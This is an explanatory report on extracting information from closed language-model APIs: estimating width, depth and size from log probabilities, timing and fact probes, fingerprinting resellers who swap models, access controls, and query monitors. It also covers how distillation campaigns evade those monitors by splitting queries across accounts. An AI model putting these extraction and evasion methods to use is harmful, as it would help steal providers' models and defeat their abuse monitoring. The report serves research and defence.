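OpenAI still documents log probabilities, but their availability depends largely on whether the model reasons before answering. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI accepted requests for log probabilities only when the customer had switched reasoning off. The same rule applied to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens.

According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI still provides log probabilities only when reasoning is off, Astra returns none.

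Developers have found some API limits by trial and error. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but not a request for log probabilities. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix* found that reasoning models generally allowed no sampling settings. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reported that more reasoning models now accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off.

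| Endpoint | Log probabilities | Logit bias | Token counts | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning off | Up to 20 per position, on some models | On some models | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, reasoning on | Probably none | Unclear | Yes, including hidden reasoning | Yes |
| Anthropic | No setting | No setting | Yes | Yes |

NightVision, a method Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, needs a temperature of 2 and the log probability of each token the model writes. Some of OpenAI's models seem to offer both. Anthropic's models don't, and GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't.

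### Measuring width by repeated sampling

The 2024 attacks used logit bias to fill a table with logits for the same tokens under every prompt. Without logit bias, a customer learns a token's log probability only when the model happens to write that token. NightVision repeats each request until chance has filled in enough of the table:

1. The attacker searches for prompts that leave the model undecided about what comes next. Strings of five random characters, drawn from scripts and symbols such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, work well. The search changes one character at a time and favours changes that make the likeliest next token less likely. It keeps the best 20,000 prompts.
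2. The attacker requests a single token after each prompt, up to a million times, and records each token with its log probability.
3. The attacker puts the results in a table and repeatedly deletes the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps, until no gaps remain.
4. The attacker estimates the width from the singular values of what is left.

Suppose two prompts have each produced "red", "blue", "green" and "gold", and a third has produced only "red". The three prompts share only one token. Deleting the third prompt leaves a more useful table, with two prompts that share four tokens. To measure a width of 4,096, the final table needs at least 4,096 prompts and 4,096 shared tokens.

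The temperature $\tau$ helps because the server divides every logit by it before applying the softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.844 to 0.629 and raises that of "Rome" from 0.042 to 0.140. Since every logit shrinks by the same factor, the number of independent directions doesn't change. The choice of prompt matters more. A temperature of 2 cut the combined probability of the 100 likeliest tokens from 68 to 14 per cent for one well-chosen prompt, but the figure was still 34 per cent for a poorly chosen one.

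Even with ideal prompts, the method needs an enormous number of samples. If all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, then after $N$ samples from each of $D$ prompts, the expected number of tokens seen under every prompt would be

$$V\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{N}\right]^{D}$$

With a vocabulary of 128,256 and 20,000 prompts, it takes about 1.1 million samples per prompt for this number to reach 4,096. Deleting awkward prompts reduces the number of samples needed, but real probabilities are uneven, which increases it. OpenAI's list of 20 log probabilities would help only a little, because repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens.

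The last step is also harder than it was in 2024, mainly because the singular values now decline gradually into the rounding errors instead of falling sharply at the true width. Ellis and colleagues square the values, compress the large ones with the arctangent function, and look for the sharpest bend within a range set by changes in slope. They then round the answer up to a multiple of 128, because most designers choose such widths. Log probabilities also differ from logits by a constant for each prompt, but this adds at most one direction and is easy to allow for.

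For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the range ran from 3,585 to 4,730 and the bend was close to the true value. Llama-3.1-8B has the same width, but its range ran from only 1,655 to 3,077 even after a million samples per prompt, so the estimate had to be too low. More samples might have fixed this, but an attacker who doesn't know the true width can't easily tell that more are needed.

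### Depth and parameter count from response time

NightVision estimates depth by timing prefill. In each layer, the model compares every token of the prompt with the tokens before it, so this part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of $\ell$ tokens, a model with $L$ layers and width $d$ takes about

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues find them by timing open models of known width and depth. They then time the target on long prompts, asking for only one token of output, and solve for $L$.

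Suppose a reference model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes 0.6 seconds longer on a 20,000-token prompt than on a 10,000-token one. A target with an estimated width of 5,120 takes 1.125 seconds longer. Its depth is then

$$L = 32 \times \frac{1.125}{0.6} \times \frac{4{,}096}{5{,}120} = 48$$

The timing measures the product of depth and width, so an error in the width causes an error in the estimated depth. If the attacker had underestimated the width as 4,096, the same timings would give 60 layers instead of 48.

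The third step turns width and depth into a parameter count, by assuming that the target is built like Meta's Llama models. With $V$ for the vocabulary size, the formula is

$$P = 2Vd + 13Ld^2 + (2L+1)d$$

The first term counts the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The second counts the layers. Each has $2.5d^2$ weights for comparing tokens with one another and $10.5d^2$ for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The last term counts small scaling factors. For a model like Llama 3 8B, with $d = 4{,}096$, $L = 32$ and $V = 128{,}256$, the terms are:

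- 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 = 1.051 billion
- 13 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.979 billion
- 65 × 4,096 = 0.0003 billion

They add up to 8.03 billion, the actual size of Llama 3.1 8B. This match is expected because the 13 comes from Llama 3 8B's own proportions.

The formula is much less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, because it counts one feed-forward part per layer and these models have many. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936, from which the formula estimates 3.2 billion parameters. The model actually has 30.5 billion, of which it uses 3.4 billion for each token. Ellis and colleagues used a model's real proportions instead of the defaults when they knew them, but an outsider would not know them for a secret model.

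### How accurate NightVision was, and what it would cost

Ellis and colleagues developed the method on seven open models and tested it on 32 others, with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters.

| Estimate | Average error | Models and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 23% | All 32 models |
| Width | 9% | Mixtures of experts only |
| Depth and parameter count | About 53% | At least 3 billion parameters, true width supplied |
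| Width, depth and parameter count together | About 40%, 25% and 65% | Larger models, estimated width, 800 billion tokens each |

The estimated width was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for 12. The largest errors were 49 to 64 per cent, all on models that were not mixtures of experts. Estimates of depth and parameter count were often off by more than 100 per cent for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because processing the prompt takes up less of their response time. Estimates for some larger models were more accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, given the true width, the depth estimate was off by 16 per cent and the parameter count by 14 per cent.

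NightVision's estimates of the parameter count have an average error of 53 per cent. Nineteen of the test models have at least 3 billion parameters, and most of these have between 3 and 9 billion. Guessing 5 billion for all 19 would give a lower average error of 43 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the guess, because choosing 5 billion requires knowing the answers. Still, the averages don't show that the timings add much to a rough idea of the size.

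The paper is also unclear about mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Its results include these models, and its timing tests include one with 30 billion parameters, but its list of limitations describes the timing estimates as untested on "MoE deployments". This may refer to commercial services, which can spread the experts over many processors. The gap matters because most of the strongest open models are mixtures of experts, and many secret ones may be too.

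NightVision typically needed about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens per target, or 400 billion. The largest test made 20 billion requests and used 800 billion tokens, about 40 for each request, so the typical budget corresponds to roughly 10 billion requests with one output token each. GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the bill would be

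$$390{,}000 \times \$5 + 10{,}000 \times \$30 = \$2.25\text{ million}$$

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 exactly for $800. Sending 10 billion requests at 1,000 a second would take 116 days, during which the provider could replace the model. Timing measurements require only about 10 million tokens, which would cost around $50 at $5 per million input tokens, but they are of little use without the width.

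Ellis and colleagues ran every model themselves, each on a single Nvidia processor, and timed one request at a time with no other traffic. On a commercial endpoint, the timings would also depend on network delays and other people's requests. The timing prompts repeated a fixed passage, which a provider's prompt cache would match, so an attacker would have to vary the start of each prompt.

The attacker would also need to know how fast the provider's hardware is. Ellis and colleagues corrected for a change between two types of Nvidia processor and still had average errors of about 50 per cent. But the correction uses other models running on the same hardware as the target, and an outsider rarely knows which models those are. Some designs also need their own constants. The Qwen3.5 models, for example, didn't fit the line for the other models because they replace part of the attention mechanism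 with one whose computation grows more slowly with prompt length.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Another method needs only the text of a model's answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. Unlike the answer to a sum, the year a small museum opened can't be calculated, so the model has to store it. Even if the year can be narrowed to between 1500 and 2025, picking the right one takes about nine more bits of information. Experiments suggest that models store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing more facts takes more parameters.

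Li wrote 1,400 questions and used six models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of difficulty. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Many of the questions ask when an institution opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

The score $A$ is the average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li compared it with the known sizes of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

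$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + c$$

where $N$ is the parameter count in billions and $c$ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore add 15.9 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9. The difference of 20.7 points corresponds to a factor of $10^{20.7/15.9}$, or about 20, and Li's estimates are accordingly 4.7 trillion and 236 billion.

When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90 per cent range extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The range should be wider for the largest closed models, because only two of the calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters.

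For mixtures of experts, the score follows the total parameter count more closely than the number of parameters used per token. The method could therefore complement timing, which mostly reflects the computation done per token. The calibration would soon be out of date if the relationship between size and knowledge changed, but that relationship appears stable. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones scored no higher on knowledge for their size than older ones, although small models had improved greatly at reasoning.

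A model that knows an answer but declines to give it gets no credit, and losing ten points this way cuts its estimated size by more than three quarters. Li's estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus, tested without reasoning, were 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the apparent decline to more frequent refusals and treats these estimates as lower limits.

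Reasoning can also change the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which multiplied its estimated size by 12 even though its weights were the same.

### Why the estimates kept changing

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two readers reran its code, found two serious errors, and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*.

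The first concerned scoring, which in that version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. A small model that answered 10 of a tier's 200 questions correctly and 100 wrongly would score −0.45 for the tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often, and narrowed the gap between small and large models. The line relating score to size was therefore flatter, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model than it would have if negative scores had been kept.

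The second error was in the questions. The readers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, because several people shared a name. Correcting both errors lowered the estimates for the largest models from around 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The readers claimed only that the method was too sensitive to such choices, not that 1.5 trillion was right.

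Li agreed in a reply, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, without any review. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across ten variations of the scoring rule and calibration set. Li concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The revised paper drops the penalty, removes 89 questions and reports ranges. This is a clear improvement, but the size of GPT-5.5 remains uncertain. In the earlier reply, Li estimated it at 7.6 trillion parameters without a penalty. The revised paper, also without a penalty, gives 4.7 trillion.

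The rule that best fits the open models isn't necessarily the right one either. The readers found that a penalty of a quarter of a point fitted those models better than Li's rule, but they thought the sizes it gave for the secret models were too low. OpenAI confirmed the widths that researchers measured in 2024, but nobody outside the companies can check any of these size estimates. The estimates are useful for little beyond rough comparisons between models that refuse about equally often.

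### Recognising a known model

Identifying a model is easier than estimating its size, because the investigator can compare its answers with those of known models. LLMmap, published in 2025, sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts, turns the answers into lists of numbers, and looks for the closest match in a database. Li cites an accuracy above 95 per cent across 42 model versions.

Another method, Model Equality Testing, collects answers to the same prompts from two endpoints and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, without identifying the model. Li also cites a study in which Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published and found that 11 gave detectably different answers.

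Wrong answers can also indicate whether two models are related. Two unrelated models may both give the correct year a museum opened, because they were trained on the same websites, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year. Li measures how often two models make the same mistake on obscure questions. Consecutive GPT-5 releases shared less than 10 per cent of these mistakes, which Li takes as evidence that OpenAI had retrained the model each time.

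Where an API offers log probabilities, they give a more precise fingerprint than text does, because a small change to a model can alter the numbers without altering the text. One example is the signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's last layer.

Output timing can also help identify a model, because different models often run at different speeds. Ellis and colleagues cite work by Alhazbi and colleagues that fingerprints models by the gaps between tokens and by network traffic. An eavesdropper who can't read the answers could in principle use such a method. But a timing fingerprint is specific to how one provider serves a model at one time, so it can go out of date, as Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 did.

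All these methods need examples from each candidate model. An unannounced model would have no entry in the database, so a method that always picks the closest match would give it the wrong name.

### Token counts and model families

Token counts are much easier to obtain, since nearly every API reports them. If two endpoints split text in the same way, their counts should differ by the same amount for every prompt, equal to the difference in length between any hidden text the providers add. Bo Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether this constant difference could show that two models belong to the same family.

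Chen sent 30 short and long texts to pairs of models through OpenRouter and, for each text, subtracted one model's token count from the other's. The score is the share of texts that have the most common difference. If one model's counts for three texts are 12, 20 and 31, and the other's are 19, 27 and 38, every difference is 7 and the score is 1. If the last count were 40, the score would be two-thirds.

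Across 12 pairs of models, pairs from the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated pairs scored at most 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and then tested it on 12 new pairs.

Only six of the new pairs gave enough data. Rate limits stopped some requests, account settings ruled out one model, and Google's Gemini models often answered without reporting a token count. Of the six pairs, the test rejected both unrelated ones but recognised only two of the four from the same family. With so few pairs, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent.

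In one failure, later dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43, whereas the same two models had scored 0.79 among the first 12 pairs. The provider may have changed how one of them splits text, the hidden text around the prompt, or the way it counts, but Chen couldn't tell which.

A high score is still good evidence that two endpoints process text in the same way. It doesn't show that one model descends from the other, because unrelated developers can use the same tokenizer. A low score doesn't show that two models are unrelated. A gateway operator who wanted to deceive customers could also rewrite the counts.

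### An audit of resellers

Fingerprinting is most clearly useful when a seller has a reason to lie about which model it provides. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing where they get it. Many of these services' customers live in countries where the official providers don't sell. The researchers found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the end of the study.

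The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, which gave them 24 endpoints to test. They first used LLMmap:

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5 mini | Match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
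| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | Match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked more like another model than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but less closely than they should have.

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three 3 per cent of the time and missed the substitutions 5 per cent of the time. At a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, fewer than one of the 24 commercial endpoints should have failed by chance. Model Equality Testing also rarely flagged an endpoint wrongly, but it missed 19 per cent of the substitutions.

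The closest match isn't necessarily the model that was running. Four of the 11 failures matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a dishonest service would have little reason to substitute. Two services' GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their accuracy on competition mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small could hardly do so well. These endpoints differed from OpenAI's in some way, but they probably weren't running GLM-4-9B.

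The evidence that Service H substituted another model for GPT-4o mini is stronger. The endpoint resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy fell sharply on the hard mathematics problems. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 3 per cent on those problems, compared with 14 per cent for the genuine GPT-4o mini. On a set of science questions, the two models scored 43 and 45 per cent respectively, so a customer who tried only those questions would not have noticed the swap. Service H charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI.

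Endpoints can also pass the identity test but give bad answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were almost identical, so the services may also have all bought from the same supplier.

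Response metadata was a further clue. For each endpoint, the researchers used two sets of questions to compare how much response times varied at the reseller and at the official API. In 35 per cent of comparisons, the reseller's times varied more than twice as much as the official API's. DeepSeek-Chat's response times on the mathematics problems, for example, had a standard deviation of 9 seconds at DeepSeek and 105 seconds at Service A. A reseller that switches between suppliers or retries failed requests would produce this pattern, but so would an overloaded server. Variable timing alone doesn't identify the model, and price didn't indicate quality.

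Customers can run the same checks before relying on an endpoint. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 LLMmap probes, followed by Model Equality Testing and three separate runs of a benchmark, since each can catch problems that the others miss. The checks work best when customers can compare the endpoint's answers with answers from the official API, which those in blocked countries may have to get from a colleague abroad. A reseller can change models after passing the checks, so the researchers advise repeating some probes daily or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw responses with their metadata.

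## How API design limits access and leakage

Customers who suspect a reseller of swapping models examine the model label, token counts, response times and, when available, log probabilities. Other outsiders use the same information to study secret models. A provider that withheld all of it would protect more secrets but make its own service harder to verify. Restricting who can reach a model involves less of a trade-off, because most access checks place little burden on honest customers.

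### Checking the caller before the model runs

A guessed address should fail if the endpoint checks whether the caller's credential covers the requested model. In the Claude Mythos Preview case, a guessed address reportedly worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, an employee of a contractor let colleagues use the model, and the group kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that the group had previously accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the contractor's access was probably much wider than the job required. A list of permitted models for each credential would have stopped the group even with the right address.

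The list should name the models a credential may use, because a list of forbidden models would miss any model the provider added later. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity-software company FusionAuth recommends limiting access to "the specific model that you know you need", and perhaps giving that access an end date. Changing the list should require a different credential. The intruder CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026 found the models blocked at first, but then raised the account's permissions.

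Moore also recommends short-lived credentials, which limit how long a thief can use them. Spending limits cap the charges in the meantime. The attacker who supplied the reseller Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, or about $2,100 a minute. If the stolen keys had expired after an hour, the victim could still have lost $125,000. A limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped the calls after about two and a half minutes, if the provider counted charges as they arose. Expiry works better against a thief who spends slowly. At $50 a day, the thief would stay under the limit and could take $18,250 in a year with a permanent key, but only about $2 with a key that expired after an hour.

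A program with short-lived credentials needs a way to get new ones. If it uses a permanent password for this, a thief can steal the password instead. Cloud providers can avoid the problem by issuing credentials only to programs on known machines.

User logins also need protection. IT Brew reports that in April OpenAI told members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, who use its most permissive models for security work, to switch to passkeys or physical security keys. These work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect them. They would not have protected the victims who pasted an active access token into a fake sign-up page.

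OpenAI's keys stop working within seconds of being revoked, but the owner has to notice the theft first. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief using two billion tokens a day might cause a visible spike, while one who used far fewer could go unnoticed. Giving each application its own key makes unusual activity easier to trace and lets the owner revoke one key without shutting down the other applications.

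A thief could also try a stolen key on likely model names to see whether any produced a different error. OpenAI returns the same message for models that don't exist and models the key can't access, but this hides which models exist only if both refusals take the same time. An endpoint that looked up permissions only for models that exist could reveal them through its response time, as the old Unix login program did with valid usernames.

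Providers have to give some contractors access to unreleased models, but they can give each contractor a personal account that covers only the current assignment and expires when it ends. When contractors work through a vendor, providers can also require the vendor's systems to identify who sent each request. If the vendor forwards every request under one credential, the provider can't distinguish an authorised evaluator from a colleague using the evaluator's access.

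| Control | When it acts | Effect on a stolen key | Effect on a guessed address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | When the server checks the credential | The key soon stops working | None while the contractor's access is valid |
| List of permitted models | When the server checks the model | The thief can use only the listed models | The server refuses the request |
| Identical errors | When the server refuses a request | The thief can't find restricted models by name | An outsider without permission can't confirm the guess |
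| Spending limit | Before the model runs | The bill stops growing at the limit | Little, if the intruder uses the model lightly |
| Revocation | After someone notices | The theft ends within seconds | Access ends once the provider identifies the account |
| Personal accounts for contractors | When the server checks the credential and the model | The log shows whose key leaked | The server refuses models outside the assignment |

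### A response, field by field

Once a request passes these checks, the provider must decide what to return with the answer. The sample response below, to a question about a long contract, combines fields from several APIs.

| Field and sample value | Who needs it | What it can reveal | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label: "example-5, October release" | Everyone | When the provider changes versions | Keep it and add a signature |
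| Input tokens: 2,119 | Customers checking bills | How the model splits text, and the length of any hidden text | Keep |
| Cached tokens: 1,984 | Customers checking discounts | Whether another user sent the same opening, if they share a cache | Keep, with separate caches |
| Reasoning tokens: 640 | Customers who pay for them | How long the model reasoned, and sometimes a hidden fact | Keep for billing |
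| Log probability of a token: −0.17 | Developers who need a measure of confidence, and auditors | The model's width, and a precise fingerprint | Restrict to approved users |
| Error: "not found or no access" | Developers | Whether a hidden model exists, if the wording varies | Use one wording |
| Stream timing: first token after 310 ms | Users waiting for the answer | Cache hits, depth and serving methods | Pad the messages and omit the server's own timings |

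Log probabilities are the hardest field for an API provider to decide whether to return. Since OpenAI changed logit bias in 2024, the risk of revealing a model's architecture has been a weak reason to withhold them from everyone, because Ellis and colleagues' method is inaccurate and very expensive. Distillation is a stronger reason, because a student model can learn more from probabilities than from text alone.

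Rounded log probabilities would still be useful for many purposes. If the API returned −0.2 instead of −0.17, the customer would calculate a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.84. But neither rounding nor adding a little noise did much to stop the earlier extraction methods. Giving log probabilities only to approved users would offer better protection, though it could exclude independent researchers.

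Rounding reasoning-token counts creates a billing problem. If a provider rounds up to the next multiple of 500, responses with 640 and 900 reasoning tokens both show 1,000. If it still bills the exact daily total, an attacker can send the same request 1,000 times and divide the total by 1,000 to get the average count. If it bills the rounded figure, the customer with the 640-token response pays for 360 tokens that the model didn't generate, or about one cent at $30 per million tokens. Response time also still reveals much the same information as the exact count.

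A provider can't hide how long a response takes to arrive, but it can leave its own timing measurements out of the response. OpenAI's headers include a processing time that excludes network delays, so it gives an attacker a less noisy measurement than timing the request from outside. Most customers who want to know how long they waited can time the request themselves.

The model label reveals little and helps customers, but a reseller can alter it. If the original provider signed the request, answer and label together, a reseller could not pass off another model's answer as genuine. However, the signature wouldn't show that the provider itself had run the right model.

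### Writing down what an API reveals

Reviewing fields one at a time can miss leaks from other sources. Cryptographers use a stricter method, in which they list everything a system reveals, called a leakage function, and then try to prove that the system reveals nothing else. The proof describes a simulator, a hypothetical program that is given only the items on the list. If nobody can tell the simulator's outputs from the real ones, the real outputs reveal nothing beyond what is on the list.

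Song wrote such a list for FlashProve-Next, a proposed way for providers to prove that they ran the advertised model. It starts with what the major APIs already return:

- the request, the visible answer and the reason the answer ended
- token counts, including reasoning and cached tokens
- the service tier and a code that identifies the server configuration
- stream timing and error messages

It also adds some public information, such as model updates, rules for refusing requests, maximum sizes and a log of outages. The list deliberately leaves out a global request counter, the contents of a batch and the machine that handled a request, so the system must not reveal them. If a counter numbered one of a customer's requests 5,000,000 and another an hour later 5,600,000, the customer would know that the provider had handled 600,000 requests in that hour.

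A proof that occasionally fails can also leak information. Suppose rounding errors prevent the provider from proving a fraction $p$ of honest responses, and that these failures depend on the model's hidden calculations. The chance that an attacker sees at least one failure in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is about one in a million, a million requests give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Each failure reveals something to the attacker about calculations that were supposed to be secret. Song therefore designed the tolerances so that honest responses should never fail because of rounding, assuming that the provider's software keeps its rounding errors within the published limits.

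Listing what an API leaks doesn't make the leaks harmless. Song's proof system aims to leak nothing beyond what an ordinary API does, so it still exposes the cached-token counts and response times that earlier researchers used. The first version also doesn't cover log probabilities, and according to the paper's abstract, some configurations fix the model's rough dimensions in advance. But a provider could publish such a list, called a leakage function, for its existing API without adopting the proofs. Anyone proposing a new response field would then have to add it to the list and explain why customers needed it.

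### Looking for extraction across accounts

Distillation needs only the text of the answers, so restricting the other fields in the API's response doesn't prevent it. Providers therefore also monitor what customers ask. The simplest monitors examine one account at a time, and a copier can defeat them by splitting the questions across many accounts. One account sending 1,640 maths questions a week might look suspicious, but 50 accounts sending 33 each would not.

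Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested campaigns of this size on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each scrambled internet address stood in for an account. Monitors that looked at accounts separately caught at most 1 per cent of the campaigns. Khilar, an independent researcher, then built monitors that pool the accounts and work roughly as follows:

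1. Convert each question into numbers that represent its topic, and summarise each account's questions for the week.
2. Compare each account with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks.
3. Find a group of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction.
4. Raise an alarm if the group is more unusual than almost every group in earlier weeks.

One version gave more weight to accounts whose topics had shifted furthest. Another ignored the size of each account's shift and compared only the directions. Khilar tested both on 17 weeks of data that had played no part in their design:

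| Traffic added to the week | Alarms when size counts | Alarms when only direction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a public dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, half mixed with ordinary questions | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' questions, chosen to favour maths | 0% | 4% |
| A harmless maths benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| A harmless maths benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% |
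| Nothing | 1.8% | 1.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent a week means about one false alarm a year, but that figure excludes customers who test a model from several accounts. These customers set off the alarm about as often as copiers did, because the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic but cannot determine its purpose.

Better statistics can't fully solve this. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, some group of ordinary users asks exactly the kind of questions that a campaign would. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

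$$\text{share of campaigns caught} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

For example, if queries from students with the same homework resemble the campaign's queries one week in five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, it can catch at most 5 per cent of such campaigns.

The test conditions also favoured the monitor. Copying accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts it examined, whereas 50 copying accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05 per cent. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably without raising too many false alarms. A campaign that grew slowly could lead the monitor to treat the campaign's traffic as normal.

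Evading the monitors made a campaign less useful for training another model. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 questions, the detectable maths campaign raised the student's test score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best undetected one raised it by 4.4. The smaller gain is only about 18 extra correct answers out of 400, from one student model, so the ratio between the two gains is uncertain.

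Real campaigns vary widely in how easy they are to detect. The largest that Anthropic has reported sent 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, all using the same fixed prompt. That is nearly 500 exchanges per account per day. Another campaign forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. No monitor can identify such a relay from the questions alone if its traffic looks exactly like its customers' own.

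Monitoring is even less useful against the cheaper measurements of a model's design. A provider watching for unusual volume would probably miss a caching test that costs less than $10, whereas NightVision's billions of requests would stand out even if an attacker spread them over 10,000 accounts.

### Turning timing on the customers

Accounts in the same campaign often share software, which can leave a pattern in the timing of their requests. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks for this pattern using only each request's start and end times. Suppose eight workers share 40 keys, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. The keys in use keep changing, but at most eight are in use at once. With 40 independent users, the number of keys in use at once would vary much more.

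If $X_i$ is the number of requests that key $i$ has in progress, this regularity shows up in the ratio

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

If two keys are each busy half the time, each has a variance of 0.25. When different people use them independently, their total has a variance of 0.5, so $R$ is 1. When one program alternates between them without pausing, exactly one key is always busy, so the total never varies and $R$ is 0.

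The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of a campaign. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, Khilar ranked the remaining ones above unrelated accounts 92 to 100 per cent of the time, for several common ways of spreading requests. The tests included a live system with 742 keys and recordings from a real service with up to 3,069 accounts.

On the recordings, the detectors wrongly flagged up to 4 per cent of randomly chosen groups. They also can't distinguish a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys, because both use the same kind of software. A campaign can avoid the detectors by changing how it assigns work to accounts, although this cut its speed by about 40 per cent when rate limits were tight.

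Khilar also describes a more active test. The provider flips a secret coin for each request and, on heads, holds back the end of the answer for a fraction of a second. If requests on another key start late after heads but not after tails, the same worker is probably using both keys. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate how likely the pattern is to be a coincidence. But every customer in the test gets slightly slower answers, including the innocent ones.

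### False alarms and pooled logs

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published figures on its defences. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and its safeguards have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited the results. The figures also cover only what copiers take from Anthropic's own platform, so they can't show whether the copiers have moved elsewhere.

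The defences include limits on which organisations and models can reuse a block of hidden reasoning. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and bans accounts that take part in a campaign, sometimes within two hours. At the pace of the Alibaba accounts in June, an account would have sent only about two requests in two hours.

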